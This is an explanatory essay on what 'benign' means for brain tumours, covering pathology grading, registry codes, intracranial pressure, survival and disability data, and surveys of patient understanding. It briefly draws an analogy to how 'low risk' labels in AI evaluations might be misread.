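# "Benign" and "low risk": what the labels say and how they are read

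## What does "benign" mean?

In medicine, a benign tumour is a growth that is not cancer, which means it does not invade the tissue around it or spread through the body. A patient whose doctor tells her that her brain tumour is benign may take the word in this sense, or she may take it to mean that the tumour will not harm her. The doctor usually has good evidence that the tumour is not cancer, but a brain tumour that is not cancer can still disable or kill.

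Gale's *Breaking down brain tumour terminology*, an article produced jointly by four British charities, quotes Thomas, a patient with a benign brain tumour. His balance is poor, his speech slurs, his right eye and ear work badly, and he falls over most days. Some establishments have refused him entry because they thought he was drunk, though he does not drink. Thomas writes that "benign" medically means "not harmful". It does not mean that when applied to a tumour, but the word's history makes his mistake understandable.

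Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also publish short, reassuring verdicts. After testing a new system, they may report that it poses a "low" risk of some kind, and readers may take that word to mean more than the testers found.

### What a pathologist looks for

A tumour is a mass of cells that multiply out of step with the tissue around them and keep multiplying after whatever triggered them has gone. Moles and uterine fibroids are tumours by this definition. A malignant (cancerous) tumour can invade neighbouring tissue, which means that its cells work their way in among the cells of that tissue, often leaving the tumour without a clean edge. It can usually also metastasise, which means that cells break away, travel to a distant part of the body and start new tumours there. A benign tumour does neither, though it may grow as a single mass, often inside a capsule of fibrous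 tissue, and push the surrounding tissue aside.

The Canadian Cancer Society's definition of *benign* covers both invasion and metastasis, while the US National Cancer Institute's mentions only spread to other parts of the body. The fuller definition suits brain tumours better. Gale points out that tumours that start in the brain rarely spread beyond the brain and spinal cord. This is also true of malignant ones, so a definition based only on distant spread would make almost every brain tumour benign.

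The pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis from tissue, has to predict how a tumour will behave from the appearance of a sample that a surgeon took on a single day. The National Cancer Institute's *Benign* (2020), an entry in its thesaurus of medical terms, defines a benign tumour partly by the absence of microscopic features such as severe atypia (cells that look very unlike normal ones), nuclear pleomorphism (cell nuclei of many sizes and shapes), necrosis (here, dead tumour cells) and abnormal mitoses (cells dividing in a disordered way). For brain tumours, pathologists increasingly also test for particular genetic changes.

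A diagnosis of "benign" is therefore largely a negative finding, and it depends on the sample. When a tumour contains cells of several grades, the pathologist grades the whole by its worst part, even if that part is small, so a sample that misses it will make the tumour look milder than it is. The diagnosis also describes the tumour only at the time of sampling. Some tumours that are non-malignant at diagnosis later become malignant, which doctors call malignant transformation. MyPathologyReport's *Benign*, a page written for patients, says the word is very reassuring to find in a report but warns that some patients may still need follow-up.

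### Grades and registry codes

A choice between benign and malignant is too coarse for planning the treatment of a brain tumour, so the World Health Organization (WHO) grades these tumours from 1 to 4. SEER, an American programme of cancer registries, issues instructions for tumours of the central nervous system (CNS). Its *Non-malignant CNS Solid Tumor Rules* (2021) define the grades roughly as follows.

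| WHO grade | What the tissue looks like | What doctors expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear boundary, little tendency to multiply | Surgery may cure it |
| 2 | Infiltrates its surroundings, little tendency to multiply | A higher risk that it returns |
| 3 | Signs of malignancy, such as abnormal nuclei and dividing cells | An aggressive course |
| 4 | Plainly malignant cells, actively dividing | Rapid progression, possible spread |

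Grade is different from stage, a term more familiar from other cancers. Stage describes how far a cancer has spread, which is seldom informative for brain tumours.

Tumour grades do not correspond exactly to "benign" and "malignant". SEER treats grade 1 as non-malignant and applies its rules for malignant tumours to grades 3 and 4, but a grade 2 tumour can be either, so the coder has to follow the pathologist's description. Cancer Australia, the Australian government's cancer agency, equates "benign" with grades I and II. A patient with a grade 2 diffuse astrocytoma (a tumour of the brain's supporting cells) who relied on those grades alone would think the tumour was benign, although American registries record it as malignant.

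Registries, which count the tumours in a population, need a stricter definition, so they use the code in WHO's *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, 3rd Edition (ICD-O-3)*. Four digits give the cell type, followed by a slash and one digit for behaviour: 0 for benign, 1 for borderline or uncertain, 2 for malignant cells that have not yet invaded, and 3 for malignant. A tumour's grade has a separate code. SEER uses "non-malignant" for both /0 and /1, so the term is slightly wider than "benign". The fourth edition, *ICD-O-4*, published by IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, lengthens the cell-type code to five characters.

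Meningiomas grow from the meninges, the membranes that wrap the brain, and are the most common tumours to arise inside the skull. An ordinary meningioma is benign by both grade and code. It is grade 1, and its code in guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is 9530/0. A pathologist raises the grade to 2 on finding enough dividing cells, at least three of five lesser abnormalities, or tumour cells that have entered the brain. *Intracranial meningiomas*, a review of the WHO's 2021 rules, explains that certain genetic changes put a meningioma in grade 3 whatever it looks like under the microscope.

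Brain invasion is the item on that list that conflicts with the textbook definition, under which a tumour that invades neighbouring tissue is malignant. A meningioma that has invaded the brain but has no other worrying feature gets only grade 2, and SEER does not let its coders record a meningioma as malignant just because it extends into the brain or scalp. Some doctors doubt that brain invasion alone justifies even grade 2. Tos, Kollia and colleagues (2026), in *Meningiomas classified as grade 2 due to brain invasion alone...*, trace the rule to a study in which pathologists could assess brain invasion in only 76 tumours, 22 of them invasive. They reviewed 131 grade 2 meningiomas from one American hospital. Of the 45 that were grade 2 because of brain invasion alone, 8 (18%) progressed after surgery, compared with 32 (37%) of the other 86. They suggest that a big tumour may push into the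 brain by mechanical force, without its cells being any more aggressive.

The numbers are small, and the study included no grade 1 tumours, so it cannot show that the 45 would have behaved like benign ones. The International Consortium on Meningiomas, in its consensus review *Meningioma*, also regards the link between isolated brain invasion and outcome as unclear. The dispute does show that even invasion, the property at the centre of the definition, takes some judgement to apply.

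The label also depends partly on convention. Pilocytic astrocytoma, a tumour mainly of children, is grade 1 and has the borderline code /1 in the international list, but registries in the United States and Canada record it as /3, malignant, unless it sits on the optic nerve. *The End of "Benign"* (2026) describes how the WHO moved a whole group of tumours of the pituitary, the hormone gland at the base of the brain, from /0 to /3 in 2022. A patient with such a tumour could have gone from a benign diagnosis to a malignant one with no change in the tumour.

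### The everyday word

"Benign" comes from the Latin *benignus*, "kind" or "generous", which goes back to *bene*, "well", and a verb meaning "to beget". Its opposite, *malignus*, meant "spiteful" or "ill-natured". English speakers borrowed "benign" from Old French in the Middle Ages and applied it first to people, then to things such as climates and illnesses. General dictionaries still list "kind" and "gentle", along with "harmless", which is probably how most readers would now understand the word in "a benign substance".

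Doctors still use "benign" in this everyday sense as well. The National Cancer Institute's thesaurus gives two definitions. For tumours, "benign" means non-infiltrating and non-metastasising. For other conditions, it means "mild in nature and not dangerous to health". A doctor who diagnoses benign positional vertigo, a form of dizziness brought on by head movements, means that it is mild, and a patient who hears "nothing dangerous" has understood correctly. If the same doctor calls a meningioma benign, the patient can't infer that it is not dangerous, though nothing in the wording shows that the meaning has changed. Thomas's "not harmful" is a real medical meaning of "benign", but it is the one for conditions other than tumours.

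### Kind of growth and amount of harm

A pathologist who calls a tumour benign is identifying the kind of growth, not predicting how much harm it will do. That depends in large part on things the sample doesn't show, such as where the tumour is, how large it has become, and whether a surgeon can reach it without damaging something vital. These matter a great deal inside the skull, where a growth has little room to expand before it presses on the brain, which doctors call mass effect. Cancer Australia defines benign brain tumours and warns in the same passage that their effect on the brain can be life-threatening.

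Whether a brain tumour is benign does affect how much harm it is likely to do. Non-malignant brain tumours have a better outlook than malignant ones, and they tend to have clearer borders, which makes them easier to remove and less likely to return. Some relief at the word "benign" is therefore justified, but it is a mistake to assume that a tumour poses no danger because one large source of danger is absent. Many people could make this mistake, because nearly three quarters of new tumours that began in the brain or elsewhere in the central nervous system in the United States between 2018 and 2022 were non-malignant.

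Conversely, a malignant tumour can have a good outlook. One form of medulloblastoma, a malignant tumour mostly of childhood, can be assigned grade 4, the highest grade, because of how it behaves without treatment. With current treatment, nearly all patients survive long term. Grade 4 may frighten a family more than the outlook warrants, but grade 1 would wrongly suggest that the tumour is biologically benign. A single number cannot represent both the tumour's biology and the patient's likely outcome.

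### From tumours to AI

AI developers test their systems before release, and often afterwards. An AI evaluation is a set of tests and judgements about what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. When developers release a new model, they commonly report its evaluations in a document called a system card.

Many of these evaluations concern risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An unlikely disaster can therefore be a greater risk than a likely nuisance. A risk label, such as "low", "high" or "minimal", is a word, grade or colour that sums up a judgement of risk. Some developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A statement that a model has not reached such a threshold can reassure a reader much as the word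 "low" does.

A pathologist uses "benign" to mean that a growth is not cancerous, but a patient may take it to mean that the growth is harmless. Could readers misread "low risk" in an AI evaluation in the same way?

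## How does a benign brain tumour cause harm?

A benign brain tumour does much of its harm by taking up room, which is called mass effect. A growth the size of a hen's egg can sit in the abdomen for years, pushing softer tissue aside. The adult skull doesn't stretch, so the same growth inside it has to displace brain, blood or fluid.

### Pressure inside the skull

The idea goes back to 1783, when Alexander Monro described the skull as a rigid box whose blood content must stay constant. George Kellie later brought in the cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid that surrounds the brain and fills the cavities within it. Cucciolini, Motroni and Czosnyka (2023), in *Intracranial pressure for clinicians*, write the Monro-Kellie principle as a sum:

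volume of brain + volume of blood + volume of fluid = constant

In an adult, the brain takes up 1,200 to 1,600 mL, about 80% of the space inside the skull. Cerebrospinal fluid takes up about 150 mL, and blood, most of it in veins, fills the rest. A tumour adds a fourth volume, and the pressure rises unless the other three shrink by the same amount.

As a benign tumour grows, fluid and blood leave the skull and make room for it for a while. The fluid moves into the sac around the spinal cord, which can expand a little, and some blood drains from the veins. The pressure in the skull hardly changes at first, but once no more room can be made this way, each further millilitre of growth raises it by more than the one before. At very high pressures, the small arteries of the brain begin to collapse. Cucciolini and colleagues put that point between 25 and 55 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit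 doctors also use for blood pressure), depending on the patient.

High pressure in the skull is dangerous mainly because the heart has to push blood in against it. The Scottish Intensive Care Society's *Cerebral Perfusion Pressure* defines perfusion pressure, which drives blood into the brain, as the mean arterial pressure minus the pressure inside the skull. Perfusion pressure is normally 70–100 mmHg, and the pressure inside the skull is normally 7–15 mmHg. If perfusion pressure drops, the brain's small arteries widen to keep blood flow steady, but according to Cucciolini and colleagues they can do this only down to about 50 mmHg. Below that, blood flow falls and brain cells begin to run short of oxygen.

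The last stage is herniation, in which the pressure forces brain tissue past the stiff membranes that divide the inside of the skull or down through the opening at the skull's base. The displaced tissue can compress the brainstem, which controls breathing, and the patient may die quickly.

### Working out the pressure

The steep part of this process has a simple formula. Marmarou, Shulman and Rosende (1978), in *A nonlinear analysis of the cerebrospinal fluid system and intracranial pressure dynamics*, injected small amounts of salt water into the fluid spaces of anaesthetised cats and recorded the pressure. It rose exponentially with volume, so a plot of volume against the logarithm of pressure gave roughly a straight line. They called the slope of the line the pressure-volume index (PVI), which is the volume that would raise the pressure tenfold. Rearranged, their definition becomes

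P = P₀ × 10^(ΔV/PVI)

where P₀ is the starting pressure, ΔV the added volume and P the pressure that results. The cats had an index of about 0.76 mL. For a healthy adult human the usual round figure is 25 mL. The table starts from a normal pressure of 10 mmHg and assumes that the mean arterial pressure stays at 90.

| Volume added without compensation | Pressure in the skull | Perfusion pressure |
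|---|---|---|
| 0 mL | 10 mmHg | 80 mmHg |
| 5 mL | 16 mmHg | 74 mmHg |
| 10 mL | 25 mmHg | 65 mmHg |
| 15 mL | 40 mmHg | 50 mmHg |
| 20 mL | 63 mmHg | 27 mmHg |

The first ten millilitres, about two teaspoons, raise the pressure by 15 mmHg, which takes it past the 20–22 mmHg at which doctors start treating raised pressure in adults with brain injuries. The next ten millilitres raise it by another 38 mmHg and leave the perfusion pressure far below the level at which the arteries can compensate.

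These figures are illustrations and are sensitive to the index. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests that inject fluid around the spinal cord, cites a study in which 30 adults with nothing wrong inside their skulls had an average index of 20.3 mL. With that value, 20 mL would raise the pressure to about 97 mmHg, higher than the arterial pressure, so no blood would get in. The formula also fails at the top of the range, where the arteries collapse and the curve flattens.

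### Why a slow tumour can grow large unnoticed

People walk into clinics with tumours 4 cm across and larger, although the formula gives a pressure that nobody would survive, roughly 220 mmHg, for a sphere of that size (about 34 mL). *Cognitive functioning in meningioma patients* (Meskal, Gehring and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 11 studies. In one of them, the tumours of the 54 patients averaged 79 mL, and all 54 took tests of memory and attention a few days before surgery.

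The formula applies only when volume is added faster than fluid can leave the skull. When Marmarou and colleagues gave one cat a single injection of 0.8 mL, its pressure rose from about 7 to 70 mmHg, then returned to normal within eight minutes as the extra fluid drained away. A meningioma that takes ten years to reach 34 mL adds, on average, less than 0.01 mL a day, and fluid can leave the skull much faster than that.

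The brain also adapts to the tumour. Meskal and colleagues attribute the late appearance of symptoms to the brain's plasticity, its ability to reorganise itself around damage or pressure. Brain cells may also shrink a little. Cucciolini and colleagues cite experiments in which rats' brain cells lost volume after a stroke or bleed, even on the undamaged side, but a sudden injury may not show how the brain responds to a tumour that grows over years.

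A patient whose skull has already lost most of the cerebrospinal fluid and venous blood it can displace may feel well and still be close to the point where a little swelling raises the pressure sharply. Swelling around these tumours is common. *Surgical treatment of meningiomas improves neurocognitive functioning and quality of life* (Ueberschaer, Hackstock and colleagues, 2024), a small Austrian study, found it in 8 of 18 patients, with an average volume of 26 mL, nearly as much as the average tumour (27 mL). A large mass can also block the routes by which cerebrospinal fluid leaves, which in Marmarou's model turns a passing rise in pressure into a lasting one.

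In *The story behind the data* (2018), a report by the British brain tumour charity brainstrust, a patient called Claire describes having migraines, trembling hands, trouble finding words and moments of complete blindness. Her family doctor put these down to stress. An optician noticed signs of severe pressure behind her eyes and sent her straight to hospital. The scan showed a meningioma that she compares to a grapefruit, and surgeons operated two days later.

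A tumour can also injure the tissue it touches while the pressure in the rest of the skull stays normal, so its position matters as much as its size. A small growth against the optic nerve can take a patient's sight, while a much larger one over the surface of the brain may cause only headaches. Meningiomas at the front of the skull base often press on a part of the brain involved in judgement. *Brain Tumor at Diagnosis* (Chieffo, Lino and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which patients with these tumours did badly on a gambling task that measures how people weigh immediate rewards against later losses. A relative might well mistake such a symptom for a change of character.

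### Harm by other routes

Some benign tumours cause harm without being large. Choroid plexus papillomas, which make up less than 1% of brain tumours and usually occur in children, grow from the tissue that produces cerebrospinal fluid. They can block the channels through which the fluid flows and, in rare cases, also produce too much of it. An early estimate put normal production in adults at about 0.3 mL a minute, or more than 400 mL a day. At that rate, a complete blockage would trap 20 mL in just over an hour. The body would compensate for some of the extra fluid, but the danger has almost nothing to do with the tumour's size.

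Pituitary tumours, which the WHO coded as benign until 2022, can affect the whole body through hormones. In Cushing disease, the tumour releases a hormone that makes the adrenal glands produce too much cortisol, the body's main stress hormone. Chieffo and colleagues report depression in 50–80% of cases, along with problems with memory, reasoning and language. Emotional symptoms can persist long after surgery has returned hormone levels to normal. Researchers they cite suspect that years of excess cortisol have lasting effects on the brain.

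Seizures are the typical complication of a meningioma on the surface of the brain. The tumour presses on or irritates the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and groups of nerve cells begin to fire together. For many patients, a seizure is the first sign of the tumour. A seizure led doctors to scan 4 of the 18 people in the Austrian study.

A tumour can also come back after treatment. Ueberschaer and colleagues followed 18 patients for about five years on average, and the tumour grew again in 3 of them. One of the three had a grade 1 meningioma, and the scan after surgery had shown no trace of it. Less often, a tumour becomes more aggressive. A mother tells brainstrust that doctors removed a low-grade glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells, from her son in 2002 and told the family that this "benign" tumour was very unlikely to return. By 2012 it was a grade 3 astrocytoma. Many registries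 would have recorded a tumour like his as malignant from the start, so his case illustrates loose use of the word "benign" as much as it illustrates a benign tumour changing.

Treatment can also cause harm. Surgeons have to open the skull and often have to move or cut through healthy tissue, and radiotherapy can injure the brain around its target. Claire lost her speech and part of her sight. She will take seizure medication for life because of scarring from the operation, and she gave up the career she had planned in London. The operation was urgent, and she would probably have fared worse without it, but the damage it did is still part of the harm the tumour caused her.

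### Survival and deaths

Most people with a non-malignant brain tumour survive it. The *CBTRUS Statistical Report* (2025), from the Central Brain Tumor Registry of the United States, puts five-year relative survival at 91.7% for non-malignant tumours of the brain and central nervous system, compared with 34.8% for malignant ones. Relative survival compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, so 91.7% means that for every 100 patients who would ordinarily have been alive after five years, about 92 were.

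Survival varies around that average with tumour type and age. In the *CBTRUS Statistical Report* for 2012–2016, relative survival was 99.3% for tumours of the nerve sheath, such as those on the hearing nerve, but 86.1% for craniopharyngioma, which grows close to the pituitary gland. Survival was 98.1% for patients aged 15 to 39 and 90.1% for those over 40.

*Years of life lost due to central nervous system tumor subtypes* (Gerstl, Price and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many more years the Americans who died of these tumours in 2018 could have expected to live. According to the results given in Ostrom Lab's *Brain Tumor Epidemiology Facts*, malignant tumours caused 96% of the deaths. Patients who died of a malignant tumour lost 21.2 years of life on average, and those who died of a non-malignant one lost 14.2. The total for both groups was about 380,000 years. Together, these figures imply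 roughly 700 deaths from non-malignant tumours that year, while American doctors diagnose about 72,000 such tumours annually.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the survival rate. If about 8 in every 100 patients who would otherwise have survived five years die in that time, each year's new patients should account for several thousand extra deaths, not 700. Death certificates may explain part of the gap, since a doctor may record a stroke or pneumonia and leave out the tumour. Another part is probably unrelated to tumours, because doctors find many meningiomas by accident while scanning people who are already ill with something else, and those people tend to die earlier than others their age. The true number of deaths caused by the tumours is probably between the two figures.

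brainstrust reports that 572 people in England who were diagnosed with a non-malignant brain tumour in 2014 died within a year, more than one in ten of those diagnosed. The deaths were concentrated among older people.

| Age at diagnosis | People diagnosed, England, 2014 | Alive after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 138 | 95.9% |
| 20–29 | 127 | 97.5% |
| 30–49 | 818 | 98.2% |
| 50–69 | 1,394 | 93.1% |
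| 70 and over | 1,262 | 62.8% |

Based on these rows, about four in five of the people who died were 70 or over. A 40-year-old patient had an under 2% chance of dying within the year.

It is unclear whether the tumours killed the older patients. The charity points out that adjusting for deaths from other causes raises survival in the oldest group only from 62.8% to 65.8%. But that adjustment normally relies on death rates in the general population, so it would not fully account for patients who were already unusually ill when a scan found the tumour. Nearly a third of the English patients were diagnosed through an emergency. The tumour will have caused some of those emergencies, while others will have been falls or strokes that happened to lead to a scan, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

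Oddly, one-year survival in England is also lower than five-year survival in America. This may be partly because American registries record more than twice as many non-malignant tumours per head. If the additional tumours are mostly small and cause few symptoms, they will raise America's average survival. The 572 deaths are good evidence that old people are often at high risk of dying around the time they are diagnosed with a non-malignant tumour, but weaker evidence of how many people these tumours kill.

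### Disability among survivors

Thomas, who falls over most days, and Claire both count as successes in survival figures. To find out what happens to people like them, Withrow, Al-Huda and colleagues (2025) used UK Biobank, a study that recruited about half a million British adults aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and has tracked their health records since. Of these, 467 were later diagnosed with non-malignant meningioma. The researchers searched their hospital records for ten neurological and psychological problems, starting six months after diagnosis to leave out the immediate effects of treatment. They compared the number of cases with the number expected among Biobank members of the same age and sex over the same years. Half the patients had at least five years of follow-up.

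Nine of the ten problems were significantly more common than expected. Epilepsy stood out, with 31 cases against an expected 1.6, a ratio of 18.9 (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 26.9). Visual disturbances were 6.6 times as common as expected, cognitive problems 4.4 times, limb weakness 4.0 times and depression 2.3 times.

A ratio of 18.9 sounds alarming partly because epilepsy is rare in the general population. The 31 patients with a hospital record of epilepsy during the study were under 7% of the group. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of the tumour, because 29 of the 31 had surgery around the time of diagnosis. The operation may have caused some of their seizures, but surgeons also tend to operate on tumours that are already causing problems.

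Stroke was the one exception, at 1.3 times the expected rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included the first six months, the ratio rose to 2.4 and became statistically significant. They suggest that strokes tend to happen around the time of the operation. The increase is probably the study's clearest sign of harm from treatment.

Hospital records miss patients who see only their family doctor about fatigue or low mood, so they undercount these problems. But people with a known brain tumour see more specialists, who have more chances to record them, and this could exaggerate the difference between the groups. Neither bias seems likely to account for a nineteenfold difference in epilepsy, though either could affect the figures for depression.

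Withrow and colleagues cite two smaller studies with longer follow-up that also found lasting problems. In a Swedish study, 43% of 190 patients had cognitive deficits after a median of nine years. In a Dutch study, 67% of 89 patients had at least one neurological symptom after eleven and a half years. Such percentages are harder to interpret without a matched group of healthy people, since many adults in their sixties and seventies have some neurological symptom.

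Patients tend to do better on tests of thinking after surgery than before it. In the largest study with full results in Meskal and colleagues' review, 47 of 68 meningioma patients (69%) scored low in at least one area of thinking on the day before their operation. Three months later, 27 of 62 (44%) did. The other studies that tested patients twice also found improvement, mostly in memory, attention and the ability to plan and switch between tasks, but patients generally still scored lower than healthy people.

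Both percentages need careful interpretation. The tests covered seven areas, and about one healthy person in fifteen would score "low" in any one area. By chance alone, a fair number of healthy people would score low in at least one, perhaps a third if the areas were unrelated. The patients' average scores were below the norm in every area, so the deficit was real, but 44% overstates how many were left impaired. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Only two of the five studies that tested patients both before and after surgery allowed for people doing better on a test they had taken before.

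Ueberschaer and colleagues waited about six months before retesting, partly to reduce this effect. The 18 patients they retested improved in memory and in reacting under stress, and reported more energy and fewer physical limits on daily life. Their average scores were already within the normal range before the operation. Many of the enrolled patients skipped the retest, mostly because the tests were long and tiring, so the 18 may have been the fitter ones.

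All these patients had tumours that seemed to need an operation, but many meningiomas don't. Small ones usually need only regular scans, with surgery if they grow, cause symptoms or begin to displace the brain. One study in Meskal's review tested 21 people whose tumours were being monitored this way. The tumours averaged about 6 mL, and the patients did somewhat worse than healthy people of the same age on working memory and speed but better on remembering words. Withrow and colleagues cite an American registry study of nearly 50,000 meningioma patients in which just over 40% had surgery, though the registries probably missed some operations.

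## What do patients and doctors hear in the word?

Surveys have repeatedly found people who think "benign" means cancer, a mistake that frightens them needlessly. Other people know that a benign tumour isn't cancer but wrongly conclude that it can't hurt them. This second mistake is much harder to detect, because someone who makes it will usually define the word correctly.

### What the public thinks it means

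In *Words and meanings in cancer communication*, Fitzpatrick, Lutchman-Singh and colleagues (2026) recruited 292 members of the public in the streets and other public places of a city in South Wales. They asked participants to imagine that, after a series of tests, a doctor told them they had a benign tumour. Participants described what they thought the term meant, then rated how worried they would feel and how confident they were in their answer. They did the same for seven other terms, including "metastasized" and "in remission".

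Two researchers independently sorted the answers into four groups, using the websites of the British health service and the US National Cancer Institute as guides. They agreed on 91.5% of all the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 276 people who answered the question about "benign", 39% understood it well, 27% partly understood it, 27% got it wrong and 7% said they didn't know.

People who misunderstood the word thought the tumour was cancerous or needed urgent treatment. One answered "a cancerous growth" and another "very bad news". They most often rated their confidence at the lowest of three levels, while people who understood the word well or partly most often chose the highest.

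It is less clear how the answer "harmless" was scored. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the wrong answers as ones about cancer or urgent treatment, so "harmless" presumably counted as full or partial understanding. If so, the 66% scored as understanding the word at least partly may include people who would badly underestimate a benign brain tumour, and most of them would be confident that they had understood.

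People who misunderstood "positive" or "progressing" were also confident. About 12% took positive test results for good news, and 7% thought a progressing tumour was getting better. Fitzpatrick and colleagues consider such words the most dangerous because their everyday meaning differs so much from the medical one. They put "benign" in a safer group because people can more or less work out its medical meaning from the general one.

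Someone who knows that a benign ruler is a kindly one can guess that a benign tumour is the better sort to have, but she may also take "benign" to mean "harmless" rather than just "not cancer". She may take longer to discover this mistake than a patient who thinks her positive result is good news. That patient will probably learn the truth when her doctor starts to arrange treatment, whereas someone with a benign tumour may be offered only a yearly scan, which need not correct her.

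People can also misunderstand other medical words because of their everyday meanings. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 215 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair who had no medical training. Only 21% realised that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news. Only 2% knew that an "occult" infection is a hidden one, fewer than the share who thought it had something to do with a curse.

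However, 96% of people in the survey understood that a negative cancer test is good news, although "negative" usually describes something bad. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that people learned this from Covid tests. If they are right, people can learn a medical meaning even when it conflicts with the everyday one. Plain words still worked better. When the doctor said that a blood culture was negative, 87% understood, compared with 97% when told that there was no infection in the blood.

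### Why surveys disagree

Patients in clinics often understand "benign" better than the shoppers in South Wales did. In a Boston survey by Khang, Karatas and colleagues, 89% of dermatology patients picked the right meaning, according to AJMC's *Knowledge gaps persist in patient understanding of skin cancer related terms*. In Colorado, Verosky and colleagues (2022) asked people due for a screening mammogram to define eight terms in their own words, and 73% defined "benign" correctly (*Patient comprehension of breast pathology report terminology*).

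Hayes, Dua and colleagues found much poorer understanding at an oral surgery clinic in London, where a third of patients chose "don't know". Becker's Hospital Review lists "benign" as one of the two least understood terms in that survey. The table adds three more surveys: *Patients' understanding of words used to describe lumps* (Bristol, 2006), *Patients' understanding of medical terminology used in the breast clinic* (2013), and *Enhancing Communication in Dental Clinics through Understanding Oral Medicine Terminology* (Saudi Arabia).

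| Survey | Who answered | Result for "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol, 2006 | 204 ear, nose and throat patients | 19% thought a benign lump was a cancer |
| Breast clinic, 2013 | 95 patients | 66% correct |
| London, 2018 | 123 oral surgery patients, multiple choice | 33% "don't know" |
| Colorado, 2022 | 527 mammogram patients, own words | 73% correct |
| Saudi Arabia, 2022–23 | 286 dental patients, multiple choice | 74% correct, 7% "cancerous", 12% unsure |
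| Boston, 2025 | 166 dermatology patients, multiple choice | 89% correct |
| South Wales, 2026 | 276 members of the public, own words | 39% well, 27% partly, 27% wrong |

Much of the spread probably comes from who answered and how the researchers marked the answers. Recognising a definition in a list is easier than writing one. The Boston researchers also left out patients who needed an interpreter. According to Smith (2025), *Key Skin Cancer Terms Not Understood by Almost 1/3 of Patients Surveyed*, they thought their patients might have scored well because so many health workers live in the area. In London, about 27% of the patients didn't speak English as a first language. The Saudi patients answered on their phones in the waiting room, so they could have looked the words up.

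Strict marking also makes understanding in South Wales look worse than it was. Full and partial understanding together come to 66%, the same as in the breast clinic and not far below Colorado. In most of these groups, roughly two thirds to three quarters of people seem to know that a benign tumour is not cancer. A sizeable minority think it is, and others don't know.

The word "tumour" may be part of the problem. The Bristol patients found "malignant" and "tumour" the most threatening of twelve words for lumps, and 13% of the Saudi patients thought "tumour" meant cancer. Someone who doesn't know what "benign" means has to interpret "benign tumour" from the word "tumour" alone.

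Understanding the word is only part of understanding a diagnosis. American patients can often read a pathology report before a doctor has explained it, because federal rules that took effect in April 2021 require health care organisations to release results immediately. For *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 people from the waiting room of an endoscopy clinic and gave each person three invented reports on samples from the gut, one benign, one precancerous and one malignant. The participants read the reports aloud, underlined whatever they didn't understand and summarised each report in their own words.

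Most participants recognised "carcinoma" as cancer, so they could give the main finding of the malignant report. They had more trouble with the other two reports, and many could say only that something abnormal had been found, or could not name any finding. Some thought the real results were still to come. The study was small, and people might read more carefully if the report were about their own bodies, but 13 of the 15 participants had a university degree. For patients like these, a benign report may bring no relief until somebody explains it.

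### What practitioners associate with it

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also compared what the public and people who work with cancer associate with "benign". They gave participants six words, one at a time, and asked for the first words, up to three, that each brought to mind. For this comparison they excluded members of the public who knew about cancer through their work or education, leaving 254 people to compare with 82 practitioners, mostly doctors and nurses.

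The practitioners' most common first response to "benign" was "relief", followed by "good", then "noncancerous" and "not cancer". "Harmless" and "safe" tied for next. The public's most common first responses were "good", "tumour", "relief" and "happy", followed by "noncancerous" and "safe". About 6% of the public's responses expressed fear or sadness, while none of the practitioners' did.

"Harmless" was among the most common responses from practitioners, but not from the public. The researchers gave practitioners the word "benign" without "tumour", and "harmless" fits the everyday meaning of "benign", so this response doesn't mean that they believe benign tumours are harmless.

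The practitioners' work probably affected their answers too. The researchers recruited people whose jobs involved cancer, and in a cancer clinic a benign result usually means that the patient doesn't have the cancer everyone feared. A neurosurgeon who regularly removes meningiomas might answer differently. But a patient with a benign brain tumour may first hear the word from a doctor for whom it means relief, and may pick up that relief from the doctor's voice as well as the word.

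Doctors can't always look up what a term should mean. *Misleading terminology in pathology* looked for definitions of pathology terms in sources that specialists commonly consult and found only 111 of a possible 416. The sources often used or described a term without defining it.

### From "not cancer" to "harmless"

A patient can define "benign" correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Her reasoning might go like this:

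1. The tumour frightened her because it might be cancer.
2. The doctor says it is benign, so it is not cancer.
3. The thing she was afraid of is therefore not there.
4. If the tumour were dangerous in some other way, the doctor would have said so.
5. The tumour is therefore not dangerous.

Everything up to step 3 is correct. Step 4 is an assumption about the doctor, and a reasonable one in most conversations. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the occasion calls for, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. If a mechanic says the noise in your car isn't the engine and hands you the keys, you assume the brakes work. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it.

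One of Grice's tests for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction. A doctor can say without contradiction, "Your tumour is benign, but it is pressing on the nerve to your eye," whereas "Your tumour is benign, but it has spread to your liver" contradicts the textbook definition. Harmlessness is therefore not part of the medical meaning of "benign tumour". Patients can easily infer it, but a doctor can prevent this inference by adding a clause like the one about the nerve.

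Some patients probably skip step 4. They know that a tumour is dangerous if it is cancer, and they conclude that it is not dangerous if it isn't. This is a fallacy, known as denying the antecedent, but people commonly reason this way and are often right to. A child whose father says "If you tidy your room, you can have an ice cream" understands that an untidy room means no ice cream. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky called this an invited inference. The child is right because the father has in mind only one way to earn the ice cream, but a brain tumour can do harm without being cancer.

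Pairing "benign" with "malignant" makes the mistake easier. Pathologists use the two words to sort tumours into kinds, but in everyday English they are opposite ends of a scale with a middle ground. Laurence Horn, another linguist, has described how listeners take a denial to mean the opposite, so that they hear "she isn't happy" as "she is unhappy". In the same way, a patient who hears that her tumour isn't malignant may conclude that it is harmless.

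### When the inference is reasonable

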